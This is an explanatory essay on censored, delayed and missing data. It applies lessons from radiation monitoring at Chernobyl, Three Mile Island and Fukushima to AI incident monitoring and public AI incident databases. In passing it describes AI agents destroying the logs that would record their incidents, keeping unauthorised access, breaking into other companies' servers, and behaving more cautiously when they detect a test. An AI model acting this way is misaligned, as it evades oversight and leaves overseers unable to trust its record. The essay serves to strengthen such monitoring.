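The best-fitting curve is the one with the highest product. For these readings, the textbook gives a median of 2.8 and Kaplan–Meier gives 5. Twelve readings are too few for either figure to be reliable, and according to the chapter, maximum likelihood can be badly biased for samples of 15 or fewer.

Maximum likelihood also works less well for means than for medians, because the mean depends heavily on the largest values and the fitted curve may match those poorly. For means, the chapter's preferred method keeps the measured values and uses a fitted curve only to fill in the non-detects, which gives 7.8 here.

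With enough data, it is worth handling readings below a threshold properly. In *Estimation of descriptive statistics for multiply censored water quality data*, Helsel and Cohn (1988) found that properly handled "less than" values often contain nearly as much information as actual measurements would have.

Substitution can also create or hide a difference between groups. The textbook takes two groups of samples whose means differ by a standard test (p = 0.04, meaning that chance alone would produce so large a difference 4 percent of the time). It then hides every value below 1, which removes 70 percent of one group and 23 percent of the other. The groups still differ when the hidden values are replaced with zeros (p = 0.01), but not when they are replaced with ones (p = 0.19). Deleting the hidden values would be worse, because it would compare the top 30 percent of one group with the top 77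 percent of the other.

A change in the reporting limit can look like a trend. Tavares and Sampaio (2026), in *Source apportionment of eleven trace metals across six São Paulo river basins*, examined Brazilian river records going back to 1978. Changes in the laboratories' reporting limit largely explained the apparent rise in zinc, which was the strongest of any metal. Nickel's median also appeared to increase, even though its reporting limit stayed the same and the share of samples below that limit rose from 80 to 97 percent.

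To avoid this, Tavares and Sampaio also tracked the share of samples above a fixed legal limit. If an AI company starts saving conversations with classifier scores above 0.6 instead of 0.8, it will store more conversations and their average score will fall, even if the chatbot behaves the same. The company could similarly make the two periods comparable by counting only scores above 0.8 in both.

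The simplest remedy is to record the measured value instead of marking a low reading as a non-detect. EPA tells laboratories to report every result as measured, with its uncertainty, even when subtracting the blank gives a negative number. A negative concentration is physically impossible, but keeping these results lets negative errors cancel positive ones in the average. For an AI monitor, this means saving every score, or at least a random sample of the low ones.

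### Readings stuck at the maximum

The opposite problem is saturation. A dosimeter whose scale ends at 10 shows 10 whether the dose was 10 or 10,000. Similarly, a review team that can process 50 tickets a day will log 50 incidents whether there were 60 or 600.

Saturation can distort an average more than non-detects can. A non-detect lies between zero and the detection limit, so the error in each value cannot exceed that limit. A saturated reading gives only a lower bound on the true value, so its error has no upper limit.

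Suppose a monitor measures how long AI agents keep access they should not have, and its timer stops at 60 minutes. Six incidents last 5, 10, 15, 20, 30 and 40 minutes, and four more reach the 60-minute limit. The average reading is 36 minutes. If one of those four lasted 30 days, the true average would be about three days.

Maximum likelihood can also give an estimate here if the analyst assumes a shape for the distribution of incident durations. The simplest assumption is that an incident is equally likely to end in any minute, however long it has already lasted. The estimated average duration is then the total recorded time divided by the number of incidents that ended before timing stopped, or 360/6 = 60 minutes. This assumption rules out a small group of incidents that last for weeks because nobody is looking for them, and those may matter most.

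### Reporting rules as thresholds

A reporting threshold censors data. Suppose companies must report to an authority any AI incident that costs someone at least $10,000. Last year there were ten incidents at $12,000 each, and this year there are ten at $9,000 each. The authority's count falls from ten to zero, although the number of incidents is the same and the total loss has fallen by only a quarter.

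The authority knows less than the laboratory. The laboratory knows it had six non-detects, but the authority receives no form for a $9,000 incident, so it does not know whether there were ten of them or 10,000. Statisticians call such data truncated. An authority could turn truncated data into censored data by asking each company only how many smaller incidents it had.

According to *Administrative Censoring in Ecological Analyses of Autism and a Bayesian Solution*, ignoring values below a threshold is harmless when there are few of them and the threshold is small compared with most of the measurements. AI incidents may well meet neither condition. In the hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, a rule that covered only major harm would have left out more than 99 percent of the incidents.

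### Reports that have not arrived yet

Suppose 100 AI incidents occur every month. Companies report 20 percent of each month's incidents by the end of that month, 50 percent by the end of the next month and 80 percent by the end of the month after that. A public register then fills up as follows.

| Month of incident | Count at end of July | Count at end of August | Count at end of September |
|---|---|---|---|
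| July | 20 | 50 | 80 |
| August | – | 20 | 50 |
| September | – | – | 20 |

The first count for each month was 20, so nothing changed between July and September. At the end of September, however, the last column of the register shows 80, 50 and 20, which looks like a steep decline. A company that had released a safer model on 1 September could cite these figures as a 75 percent fall since July.

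Insurers need to correct for claims that customers have not yet filed, and many works cover this correction. One of them, *Modeling the number of hidden events subject to observation delay* (2019), notes that ignoring unreported events leads to a systematic underestimate. Epidemiologists call the correction nowcasting. *Machine learning in an expectation-maximisation framework for nowcasting* (2025) distinguishes it from forecasting because the events have already happened and only the reports are missing.

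In its simplest form, the analyst divides each count by the share of reports expected so far:

estimated incidents = reports so far / expected share reported by now

This gives 80/0.8, 50/0.5 and 20/0.2, which are all 100.

Dividing the first month's count by the share of incidents usually reported in that month gives a wrong estimate when reporting habits change. If a new legal deadline raises the share from 20 to 40 percent, the register will contain 40 of September's 100 incidents after a month, and dividing by the old share gives an estimate of 200. If companies' lawyers slow reporting and the share falls to 10 percent, the estimate is 50. Either error looks like a real change in the number of incidents until later reports arrive.

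Reporting delays can also change for a whole group of incidents at once. After OpenAI's breach of another company in the summer of 2026, other firms made belated reports that no table of past delays would have predicted.

Estimates for recent months are also noisy. Even if the 20 percent is exactly right and companies report independently, the first count will typically be off by about 4, and dividing by 0.2 raises the error to about 20 incidents. If only five incidents occurred in September, there is a 33 percent chance that companies reported none of them by the end of the month, and the estimate would then be zero.

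The expected shares are hard to estimate. An analyst can measure a delay only after the report arrives, so long delays are missing from recent data. *Modeling the occurrence of events subject to a reporting delay* (2019) describes observed delays as "right-truncated" for this reason. Suppose the register opened in July, and in September the analyst assumes that no more July incidents will be reported after the first 80. The shares then appear to be 25, 62.5 and 100 percent instead of 20, 50 and 80. Dividing by them gives 80 incidents for every month. This removes the false decline, but every month's total is 20 percent too low.

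An incident that nobody ever reports has no delay at all, and the correction cannot recover it.

### Records that no longer exist

Statisticians sort missing data by why it is missing, using a classification that goes back to a 1976 paper by Donald Rubin.

Data are missing completely at random when the chance of losing a record does not depend on its contents or on anything else about the case, as when a storage fault wipes every hundredth transcript. The surviving transcripts are then a smaller but still fair sample.

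Data are missing at random when the chance that a record is lost depends only on information the analyst still has. Suppose a chatbot has 6,000 conversations on its website and 4,000 on its mobile app, and the app loses half its transcripts regardless of content. Reviewers find 6 incidents in the 6,000 website transcripts and 8 in the 2,000 surviving app transcripts. The raw rate is 14 in 8,000, or 0.175 percent. But each surviving app transcript represents two conversations, so the better estimate is 6 + 16 = 22 in 10,000, or 0.22 percent.

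Data are missing not at random when the chance that a value is missing depends on the value itself, even after accounting for all the observed data. This would happen if users deleted the conversations that embarrassed them. Reweighting by website and app would not help, because within each group the deleted conversations would be worse than the ones that remain.

Non-detects belong in this class because the laboratory withholds a value when it is low, a point Hartgers and colleagues (2008) make in *Evaluation of regression methods when immunological measurements are constrained by detection limits*. Analysts can manage non-detects because they know the rule that removed them, but nobody knows the rule by which users delete conversations.

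Without such a rule, an analyst can still work out the worst case. The economist Charles Manski developed this approach, which asks what the data imply if one assumes nothing about the missing part. Suppose a company has transcripts for 80 percent of its conversations, and 0.1 percent of those contain an incident. If none of the missing conversations contained an incident, the true rate is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 percent. If all of them did, it is 0.08 + 20 = 20.08 percent. In general, with coverage c and observed rate r:

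c × r ≤ true rate ≤ c × r + (1 − c)

The gap between the bounds is 1 − c, the share of missing conversations. *Partial Identification*, a set of lecture notes, derives the same result for houses whose owners never put them up for sale. More data of the same kind do not narrow the gap. An interactive lesson, also called *Partial Identification*, shows that worst-case bounds on the effect of a treatment are as wide with 5,000 observations as with 100. A company with ten billion conversations and 80 percent coverage still has a 20-point gap.

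The chatbot company's logger was off for the last seven days of June. If traffic was even throughout the month, the incident rate for June could be anywhere from zero to about 23 percent.

The upper bound counts every missing conversation as containing an incident, which nobody seriously expects. The bounds are useful because anyone who wants to report a smaller number has to state what they are assuming about the missing conversations.

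| Incident rate in the missing 20 percent | Overall rate |
|---|---|
| Zero | 0.08% |
| Same as observed | 0.10% |
| 10 times the observed rate | 0.28% |
| 100 times the observed rate | 2.08% |
| Every conversation | 20.08% |

The company can also work backward from the highest overall rate it could tolerate. If that is 1 percent, the rate among the missing conversations would have to be above 4.6 percent, or 46 times the observed rate, to exceed it. That may be implausible for transcripts lost to a poor mobile connection, but it is more plausible for transcripts that users chose to delete.

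A small random sample of the missing conversations is much more useful than any assumption about them. Suppose the company recovers 300 of them at random from a backup and finds no incidents. By the rule of three, the incident rate among the missing conversations is below about 1 percent, so the upper bound on the overall rate falls from 20.08 to 0.28 percent, ignoring chance error in the observed part. Another 300 conversations from the 80 percent the company already has would have changed the bound almost not at all. The method requires a random sample of the missing conversations, which a backup may not provide because it may have gaps for the same reasons as the main log.

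### When the incident destroys its own record

The hardest case is a monitor that fails because of the event it should record. Suppose a company runs an AI agent 10,000 times on its servers and has logs for 9,950 of the runs. Ten of those logs show an incident, a rate of 0.1 percent. But in 40 of the 50 runs without a log, the agent had damaged the server that held the log. The true rate is 50 in 10,000, or 0.5 percent, five times the logged rate.

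Coverage in this example is 99.5 percent, which is too low because the missing share has to be small compared with the incident rate, and here it is five times the rate in the logs. The worst-case bounds of 0.1 to 0.6 percent include the true rate but are too wide to distinguish a fairly safe agent from one that regularly wrecks servers.

Reweighting also fails, because it relies on surviving records of the same kind as the lost ones, and there may be no surviving logs of runs in which the agent damaged a server. More destructive incidents are less likely to leave a log, so the surviving logs also make the typical incident look milder than it was. If the agent becomes more destructive after an update, the number of recorded incidents may fall.

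The company might not know about the gap. If the damaged server held the only evidence that those 50 runs started, the company would count 9,950 runs, assume its coverage was 100 percent, and calculate an upper bound of 0.1 percent.

A company can keep track of runs that fail without leaving a transcript by having a separate machine number each run at the start and receive a short signal from it every minute until it ends. If the signals stop early, the company still has no transcript, but it knows which run failed and when. Somebody can then investigate each failed run by hand.

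## Radiation surveillance after nuclear accidents

Radiation monitors near a nuclear plant can fail in the accident they are meant to measure, much as a log can be lost when an AI agent damages the server that stores it. Investigators have spent years working out what such monitors missed, so nuclear accidents show how far gaps in measurement can mislead people. Some gaps hid real danger, and others caused alarm over doses that turned out to be small.

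### Dosimeters at the top of their scale

An explosion destroyed reactor 4 at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, at 1:23 a.m. on 26 April 1986. Most of the dosimeters available to staff could read no higher than 3.6 roentgen per hour. (The roentgen is a unit of exposure to X-rays or gamma rays.) In *The Truth About Chernobyl* (1991), the nuclear engineer Grigori Medvedev recounts that one instrument with a much wider range lay under rubble and another failed when staff switched it on. Managers reported the 3.6 limit to their superiors as the actual radiation level. When another dosimeter gave far higher readings before dawn, they assumed it was faulty.

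The dosimeters showed only that the level was at least 3.6 roentgen per hour. Beside some of the debris it was around 10,000. A dose of about 500 roentgen is usually fatal without treatment. A person would receive that dose in nearly six days at 3.6 roentgen per hour, but in about three minutes at 10,000.

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, began early on 28 March 1979, and that morning the monitor in the plant's vent stack went off scale. Investigators later had to estimate the release indirectly, partly from small dosimeters already in place around the site. Official estimates put the public's doses very low. *A Reevaluation of Cancer Incidence Near the Three Mile Island Nuclear Plant* (Wing et al., 1997) argued that doses could have been much higher and reported more lung cancer and leukaemia in areas it placed under the plume. Epidemiologists who had earlier analysed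 the same data disagreed. A stack monitor with a wider range would have left much less to dispute.

*The Need for Change* (President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, 1979) describes how a correct radiation reading caused a false alarm two days into the accident. A helicopter crew measured 1,200 milliroentgen per hour directly above the vent. By coincidence, an official at the US nuclear regulator had just calculated the same figure for ground level outside the plant, assuming a valve had stuck open. His colleagues did not know where the crew had measured the radiation, so they took the reading as confirmation and recommended an evacuation, although levels on the ground were far lower. The governor advised pregnant women and young children within five miles to leave, and about 140,000 people left the area.

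### How Fukushima lost its monitors

The earthquake of 11 March 2011 struck Japan at 14:46, and the tsunami reached the Fukushima Daiichi plant about an hour later. The Japanese government's Investigation Committee listed the damage to the radiation monitors in the interim report chapter *Emergency Response Measures Primarily Implemented outside the Fukushima Dai-ichi Nuclear Power Station*.

| Instruments | Number | What happened |
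|---|---|---|
| Fixed posts run by Fukushima Prefecture | 24 | One kept reporting |
| Posts on the plant's boundary | 8 | All stopped; power returned on 25 and 29 March |
| Monitors in the plant's exhaust stacks | 14 | All stopped |
| Germanium detectors at the prefecture's monitoring centre | 4 | Two stopped working |

The tsunami swept away four of the prefecture's 24 posts and cut the data line of another. Eighteen more could not send data because backup power failed at the base station they shared. If each post had had an independent 10 percent chance of failure, the prefecture would have lost two or three on average, but this single fault at the base station cut off three-quarters of the network.

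Some of the cut-off posts kept measuring, and the prefecture later recovered their stored readings. One post about 6 km northwest of the plant had recorded roughly 1,590 microsieverts per hour at 15:00 on 12 March. A microsievert is a millionth of a sievert, the unit of radiation dose weighted by its potential to harm the body. Normal background in Japan is around 0.05 microsieverts per hour. The reading came 36 minutes before the hydrogen explosion at Unit 1 and would have shown anyone able to see it that a large release had already begun. According to the timeline in *Resilient design in nuclear energy* (Ayoub, Wainwright and colleagues, 2024), operators had vented the reactor's containment at 14:30, when the wind had turned inland.

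With the fixed posts gone, monitoring depended on cars. The prefecture sent none out on the first night because the roads had caved in and the power was off. About 30 people with 12 vehicles assembled on 12 March, but by 21:00 the monitoring centre had stood down all but ten specialists. Roads were impassable, fuel was short, and radiation had risen after the explosion. The national government's cars arrived the next day. When officials moved the local headquarters to Fukushima City on 15 March, they left behind monitoring cars that had run out of fuel.

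The largest gap was close to the plant. Cars took intermittent readings within 20 km from 12 to 14 March and then stopped. Organised measurement resumed on 30 and 31 March, when the plant's owner, TEPCO, took readings at 33 locations. *Development and Issues of Air Dose Rate Monitoring Systems in Fukushima Prefecture* (Akimoto, 2017) describes nearly half a month with hardly any organised monitoring in that zone.

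The cars stopped monitoring the zone because its evacuation was complete and radiation levels outside it were rising, so they could do more good where people still lived. Akimoto also found that the hastily built system outside 20 km could largely track the main plumes. But the decision meant the most contaminated land had no chance of being sampled, and reweighting readings from elsewhere cannot make up for that. When the science ministry and the power companies surveyed the zone properly on 18 and 19 April, they needed 128 locations.

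Aircraft could have surveyed the area faster. On 12 March a military helicopter landed at a sports park to collect a monitoring team, found nobody there and left after about ten minutes. The team arrived by 14:30, up to 80 minutes too late. In its final report, the committee said it could not establish who had misunderstood the arrangement. The explosion at Unit 3 on 14 March then prevented another attempt, and Japan did not get its first aerial readings until 25 March. US aircraft had already mapped the contamination between 17 and 20 March. Their maps reached two Japanese agencies within days, but not the Nuclear Safety Commission, which was responsible for evaluating radiation data. The science ministry noticed this on 21 March and asked for the maps to be sent to the commission too.

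Data also went missing after collection. The local headquarters was supposed to publish its readings, but it lay inside the evacuation zone and never held its press conference. The nuclear regulator published some readings from 11 to 15 March only on 3 June. On 16 March the science ministry promptly published a very high reading, 330 microsieverts per hour, but attributed it to the wrong part of the town of Namie. It corrected the location almost eleven months later.

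*The Fukushima Daiichi Accident*, a 2015 report by the UN's nuclear agency, the IAEA, describes two assumptions behind Japan's planning: that a plant would never lose all electrical power for more than a short time, and that a nuclear accident would not coincide with a major natural disaster. A base station with limited backup power was adequate under those assumptions, so choosing one was not a sign of unusual incompetence. The US National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident for Improving Safety* (2014) recommends monitors that can run on batteries for at least a week. It also notes a problem that batteries cannot solve: a damaged plant can leak by routes that did not exist when engineers chose where to put the monitors.

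Fukushima later acquired more than 600 portable posts. Akimoto's analysis of their operating records shows considerably more missing data every winter. Snow on the ground blocks some of the radiation from the soil, so if posts drop out when snow has lowered the readings, the annual average could be too high.

### Forecasts without release data

Japan's second system, a computer model called SPEEDI, was supposed to show where the radiation would go. Given the weather, the terrain and the rate at which a plant is releasing radioactive material, it predicts doses on a map. The release rate is measured in becquerels per hour, where one becquerel is one radioactive decay per second.

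The release rate never arrived. A device that relayed reactor data out of the plant lost power one minute after the earthquake. There was a backup battery nearby, but the cable was too short to connect them when TEPCO installed the device in November 2010, and nobody replaced it in the following four months. According to the final report, connecting the battery would have made little difference, because it could have run down in about two hours and the government's own data line failed less than two hours after the earthquake. Repairing only the data line would also have achieved very little, because the device had no power.

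SPEEDI's operators used the standard fallback, running the system every hour with an assumed release of 1 becquerel per hour. The resulting maps showed the direction of the plume and which places would receive higher doses than others, but not anyone's actual dose. Most agencies that received the maps set them aside because the doses were not real. Between 11 and 16 March, government bodies also ran more than 80 calculations with invented release rates. The nuclear regulator sent an early one to the Prime Minister's Office with a warning that it was unreliable, and staff there did not show it to the prime minister.

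The unused information could have helped evacuees. On 15 March the maps showed material drifting west to northwest from 13:00 until 2:00 the next morning. Many residents of Minamisoma and Namie were leaving by road that day, and the final report concludes that those who left around 15:00 probably travelled in the same direction as the plume. The government had defined its evacuation zones as circles around the plant, with radii of 3, then 10, then 20 km.

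It is less clear whether the maps would have changed the official zones. In the *Executive Summary of the Interim Report* (2011), the Investigation Committee on the Accident at Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations accepts that the zones might have been the same, but criticises the government for not considering SPEEDI at all. The maps would have been more useful to mayors choosing evacuation routes.

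The missing release rate also affected the monitoring cars. Shimo (2021), in *View of Environmental Monitoring in Emergency*, explains that Japan's guideline told monitoring teams to consult SPEEDI when choosing where to measure. They were to go to the predicted point of highest dose, a few places near it, and a few more within a 60-degree sector downwind. Two monitoring methods that looked independent therefore both relied on the plant's data link. The prefecture's monitoring centre, the only recipient that used the 1-becquerel maps, received one set by email at about 23:00 on 11 March and used it to plan the next day's measurements.

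From 17 March the Nuclear Safety Commission worked backwards from readings on the ground:

release rate = 1 Bq/h × measured dose rate / dose rate predicted for 1 Bq/h

Suppose the model predicts 10⁻¹⁴ microsieverts per hour at a village for a release of 1 becquerel per hour, and a car there measures 20 microsieverts per hour. The estimated release rate is then 2 × 10¹⁵ becquerels per hour. This method is sensitive to small errors in the modelled wind. If the model puts the village at the edge of the plume when it was really in the middle, the predicted dose rate is too low, so the estimated release is too high.

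The commission's first results, on 23 March, suggested that infants in some places outside the evacuation zone could have received more than 100 millisieverts to the thyroid, the level at which Japan's guidelines called for iodine tablets. Experts advising the prime minister thought the estimates were too high because the calculation assumed a child who stayed outdoors 24 hours a day. The government left the zones unchanged and decided to measure some children's exposure.

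### Measuring children's thyroids

The thyroid absorbs iodine, including the radioactive iodine-131 that a damaged reactor releases. Many children who drank contaminated milk after Chernobyl later developed thyroid cancer. Soviet teams took more than 300,000 thyroid measurements in the weeks after that accident. The Fukushima survey of 26 to 30 March 2011 measured 1,149 children aged 15 or under and produced 1,080 usable results: 647 from the town of Kawamata, 299 from the village of Iitate and 134 from the city of Iwaki.

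Examiners measured radiation at each child's neck with a hand-held meter and subtracted the background radiation. The screening level was a net reading of 0.2 microsieverts per hour, which officials equated with a thyroid dose of 100 millisieverts for a one-year-old. No child reached this level; the highest reading was 0.1, and more than half of the children had a net reading of zero.

On that conversion, each 0.01 microsieverts per hour on the meter corresponded to about 5 millisieverts, so a child with a net reading of zero could easily have received a dose of that size. The possible error grew with the background radiation. A 10 percent fluctuation in a background of 0.1 microsieverts per hour corresponds to 5 millisieverts, but in a background of 2 microsieverts per hour it equals the entire screening level. The survey discarded the results of 66 children because the background had been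 too high, and of three more because their ages were unknown. This was the right decision, although children measured in a heavily contaminated place may well have had higher doses than the rest.

The delay before measurement weakened the signal because iodine-131 has a half-life of eight days. Of the iodine that a child took in on 15 March, when the largest release reached populated land, decay alone would have left 39 percent by 26 March and 27 percent by 30 March. The body also excretes some. Correcting for decay is easy if one knows when the child took in the iodine, but nobody did. If a reading is taken six days later than the conversion assumes, the actual dose is about 1.7 times the calculated dose.

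The commission had asked for children in the places where its calculation gave high doses and in the zone where residents had orders to stay indoors, so the 1,080 children were not a random sample of the nearly 300,000 in the prefecture. That choice should have made high readings more likely, which strengthens the finding for those places, but it left out most families who had fled the 20 km zone, some of whom may have been exposed to the plume on the road. If the sample had been random, the rule of three would put an upper bound of 0.28 percent on the share of the prefecture's children above the screening level, or about 800 children.

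Researchers and campaigners still disagree about what the survey can support. Critics object to the small sample, the simple meter, the background radiation and the delay. UNSCEAR, the UN committee that assesses the effects of radiation, treats the survey as useful evidence that doses were low. Tokonami and colleagues (2012) provided some independent support. In mid-April they measured 62 residents and evacuees with a spectrometer, which can distinguish iodine-131 from other sources of radiation, though only 6 to 9 percent of the iodine from 15 March remained by then. *Thyroid Doses for Evacuees from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* reported a median dose of 4.2 millisieverts for children and a maximum of 23. The sample was too small to rule out rare high doses, but the results make it unlikely that doses above 100 millisieverts were common.

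The shortage of measurements also led to overestimates. UNSCEAR's 2013 report relied heavily on models, with cautious assumptions where measurements were missing, and put the average thyroid dose of one-year-old evacuees at up to about 80 milligray. (A gray is one joule of radiation energy absorbed per kilogram, and for iodine-131 in the thyroid a milligray is equivalent to a millisievert.) UNSCEAR's 2020/2021 report used better information on releases, diet and people's movements, and lowered the top of that range to about 30 milligray.

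Fukushima Prefecture began giving its young people ultrasound scans in October 2011, after the iodine-131 had decayed. The first round found more than 100 confirmed or suspected thyroid cancers in about 300,000 people. *Thyroid Cancer Detection by Ultrasound Among Residents Ages 18 Years and Younger in Fukushima, Japan* (Tsuda et al., 2016) compared the findings with national cancer figures and reported up to 50 times the expected rate. But national figures mostly count cancers that caused symptoms, while ultrasound finds tiny ones that might never cause any. UNSCEAR attributes the excess to the scans' sensitivity, which seems the better explanation given the low measured doses. More early dose measurements would have made the dispute much easier to settle.

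### Rice

In October 2011 the governor of Fukushima declared the year's rice safe to eat. Inspectors had tested rice from 1,174 places and found none above the provisional limit of 500 becquerels of radioactive caesium per kilogram. In mid-November rice from a farm in Onami, a district of Fukushima City, tested at 630 becquerels per kilogram, and the government stopped shipments from the district. Emergency tests of rice from about 23,000 farms in the areas most at risk then found 38 farms with rice above the limit.

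A random sample of 1,200 farms from those 23,000 would have missed all 38 about 13 percent of the time. The October survey was more likely to miss them because it covered the whole prefecture, where contaminated farms were rarer. The contamination was also patchy, and one field in a mountain valley could take up much more caesium than another nearby. The October results supported a claim that few farms were over the limit, but the governor's declaration went further.

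For the 2012 harvest, Japan lowered the limit to 100 becquerels per kilogram, and Fukushima began testing every 30 kg bag. Bags passed through scanners on conveyor belts. Any bag that exceeded a screening level, set below the legal limit to allow for error, went to a laboratory for a more precise test.

| Harvest | Bags tested | Bags above 100 Bq/kg |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 10.3 million | 71 |
| 2013 | 11.0 million | 28 |
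| 2014 | 11.0 million | 2 |
| 2015 | 10.5 million | 0 |

A random sample of 1,200 bags from the 2012 harvest would have had less than a 1 percent chance of including any of the 71. The zero in 2015 is much stronger evidence than a zero from a sample, because every bag was examined and the only remaining doubt is whether the scanners missed some. Farmers had also spread potassium on their fields, which reduces the uptake of caesium, so the decline was probably real.

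The programme cost roughly 6 billion yen a year. In 2014 that was about 3 billion yen for each bag over the limit, and a bag slightly over the limit poses almost no danger to consumers. By then the testing was very poor value as a health measure. The prefecture was mostly paying to regain buyers' confidence after an assurance based on sampling had failed within weeks. It returned to sampling in most areas from the 2020 harvest.

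Fish inspectors relied on samples throughout. *Events and Highlights June 2018* (2018), an official update on the recovery, reports that 0.1 percent of 2,087 samples from Fukushima exceeded 100 becquerels per kilogram between February and April 2018, and none of 1,604 samples from other prefectures did. By the rule of three, the upper bound for the other prefectures is 0.19 percent, so their true rate could still have been higher than Fukushima's.

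### Accidents that other countries noticed first

Soviet authorities knew within hours that the Chernobyl accident was very serious, and they began to evacuate the neighbouring town of Pripyat the next day, but they did not tell other countries. On the morning of 28 April, a worker with contaminated shoes set off a radiation alarm at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden, about 1,100 km away. Forsmark's managers first suspected their own reactors and sent staff home. Within hours, Swedish scientists had found the same contamination elsewhere and traced the wind back towards the Soviet Union. The Soviet government announced the accident that evening, nearly 68 hours after the explosion.

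Governments responded quickly with the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, adopted in September 1986 and in force a month later. A country must notify others "forthwith" of an accident whose release crosses or may cross a border and "could be of radiological safety significance for another State". The notice must give the time, place and nature of the accident. The country where the accident happened, which has the most reason to stay silent, makes the first judgment about whether the release meets this threshold.

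At Fukushima, officials learned of the accident quickly. According to *Response to the nuclear emergency*, a chapter of Japan's report to the IAEA, TEPCO told the ministry in charge at 15:42 on 11 March, 56 minutes after the earthquake, that the plant had lost its main power. Officials then spent weeks finding out how much radiation had escaped and where it had gone.

Despite the convention, another release went unreported in 2017. In early October, stations across Europe detected harmless concentrations of ruthenium-106, a radioactive metal that does not normally occur in the air, but no country reported an accident. *Airborne Concentrations and Chemical Considerations of Radioactive Ruthenium from an Undeclared Major Nuclear Release in 2017* (Masson et al., 2019) compiles more than 1,300 measurements from 29 countries. The pattern of concentrations and winds pointed to a release of about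 250 trillion becquerels in Russia's southern Urals on 25 or 26 September.

The samples also gave evidence about the cause. A reactor accident releases a mixture of radioactive elements, but the samples contained almost none except ruthenium. The ruthenium's chemical form and its age, about two years since the fuel had left a reactor, suggested that it came from a plant that reprocesses spent fuel. The Mayak complex in the southern Urals reprocesses spent fuel, but Russia denied that an accident had happened there.

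Stations that detected nothing also helped narrow down the source. If a release from a candidate site would have carried ruthenium over a station on a certain day, and the station found none, that site becomes a less likely source. The analyst can infer this only if they know that the instrument was running and how small an amount it could detect.

### Volunteers with Geiger counters

After the Fukushima accident in 2011, the authorities failed to supply accurate data, and Japanese residents who distrusted the official figures built mobile detectors and published open radiation maps (Van Oudheusden, 2020, *Residents Rallied to Measure Radiation After Fukushima*). The best-known group, Safecast, now has thousands of devices around the world, but nuclear researchers are often reluctant to use its measurements.

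Volunteers measure radiation where they live or drive, so an average of their readings describes roads and towns better than forests or evacuated land. This uneven coverage does not make an individual reading wrong, and anyone with a calibrated detector can return to the same place and check it. Volunteers can be particularly useful for testing an official claim about one street, because that does not require a representative sample.

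Independent groups kept some radiation data public after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, but their coverage had gaps. Safecast (2022) reported that every official Ukrainian website with public radiation data eventually went offline, some because of power cuts, broken phone networks or reported cyberattacks. The energy ministry apparently also kept its systems offline for security reasons. SaveEcoBot, a Ukrainian non-profit group, supplied some government readings to the public during the outages. Safecast keeps copies of its database in several countries and its detectors can store years of readings, so the data can survive a lost connection. But when Russian troops occupied the Chernobyl site, Safecast had only old readings from there and no live monitors, so it could not tell people whether levels had just changed.

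### What carries over to AI

The most direct parallel is shared dependence. A company's classifier, dashboard and review team may all read from the same logging service. If that service stops, all three stop reporting at once, like the 18 posts that relied on one base station. The number of monitors is therefore a poor guide to how well they would survive a fault. The company can test this by switching off the logging service during a drill and seeing what still works.

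Companies can also use relative information when they don't know the absolute scale, as Japan could have done with the 1-becquerel maps. Suppose an AI monitor's sensitivity is unknown but similar across products. If it flags one product ten times as often as another with the same kind of users, the product with more flags deserves attention first, even though its actual number of incidents is unknown.

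The comparison is weaker on units of measurement. Masson and colleagues could combine readings from 29 countries because a becquerel is the same everywhere. AI incidents have no common unit, and one database can count an event that another excludes, so adding their counts together may produce a number with no clear meaning.

Radiation also has a known background level. *Insights Concerning the Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Accident Vol. 1* describes routine surveys by all 47 Japanese prefectures, which gave scientists normal levels to compare with the 2011 readings. An AI company may have last month's flag rates, but a new model, tool or group of customers can change the rates of both false alarms and incidents. The company would need to measure its background rates again after each change.

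Late evidence is easier to interpret for radiation than for AI systems. Iodine-131 decays at a fixed rate, so a scientist who knows when a child took it in can correct a reading made two weeks later. If a company has deleted half of its transcripts, an investigator has no similar rule for estimating what the deleted half contained. An AI model might also act more cautiously when it detects a test, whereas iodine-131 behaves the same whether or not anyone is measuring it.

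The greatest difference between nuclear accidents and AI incidents is in what outsiders can detect. Sweden discovered the Chernobyl accident without Moscow's cooperation because the wind carried radioactive material to Swedish detectors. Some AI incidents also leave traces elsewhere, for instance when an agent breaks into another company's servers, and outsiders have discovered incidents this way. But when a chatbot gives one customer harmful advice, the evidence is in the company's transcript and perhaps on the customer's phone. If the company does not look and the customer does not complain, outsiders will not learn of the incident.

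## Public databases of AI incidents

When a chatbot harms one customer in private, outsiders can learn of it only if someone tells a journalist, goes to court or posts the conversation online. Public databases collect the incidents that become public in these ways. They are still the main record of AI harm for people outside the companies, and the number of incidents in them is rising.

### How incidents enter the databases

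The AI Incident Database depends on volunteers, who submit mostly news articles, with some legal filings, academic papers and social media posts. Human editors decide what to accept. Mengesha and colleagues, one of whom works for the organisation behind the database, report that it had received 5,866 submissions by mid-2026. Of these, 123 named contributors had sent 4,932, an average of 40 each. Most contributors submit articles they happen to come across rather than searching for incidents. The count therefore depends on the reading habits of a fairly small group, and it could fall if a few busy contributors lost interest.

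The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor is largely automatic. A news service supplies articles grouped by event, and language models classify each group as an incident, a hazard or unrelated. The third database, AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies), has human curators and a broader subject than AI incidents alone.

| Database | Who selects entries | What one entry covers | Size in 2026 |
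|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Volunteers and editors | One event, sometimes a cluster of related events | 1,460 incidents |
| OECD monitor | Language models | News about one event within about four days | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards |
| AIAAIC | Curators | One incident or controversy | Very roughly 1,400 incidents that the AI Incident Database lacks |

The AIAAIC figure is inferred from *Whose Risks Count?*, which found 2,872 distinct incidents in AIAAIC and the AI Incident Database combined in September 2026.

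The OECD monitor lists six times as many incidents as the AI Incident Database, partly because it counts differently. Suppose a man dies after a chatbot encourages him to harm himself. Newspapers report the death in March, his family's lawsuit in June and a wider debate about chatbots in October. Editors at the AI Incident Database would normally group all these articles under one incident. The OECD's software compares articles only within a rolling four-day window, so it could create three entries. The OECD monitor also includes some articles about trends or possible weaknesses that describe no particular event. The AI Incident Database is carefully edited, but its standard of proof is loose because its definition requires only an "alleged" harm or near harm.

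*Whose Risks Count?* removed OECD entries in which no harm had occurred or AI had played no part, then merged duplicates across the three databases. This left 9,001 distinct incidents since 2016. Where the records gave both dates, the median gap between the start of the harm and its date in the database was 117 days, and for a quarter of incidents it was 485 days or more. Any chart of incidents by the date they happened will therefore undercount recent months.

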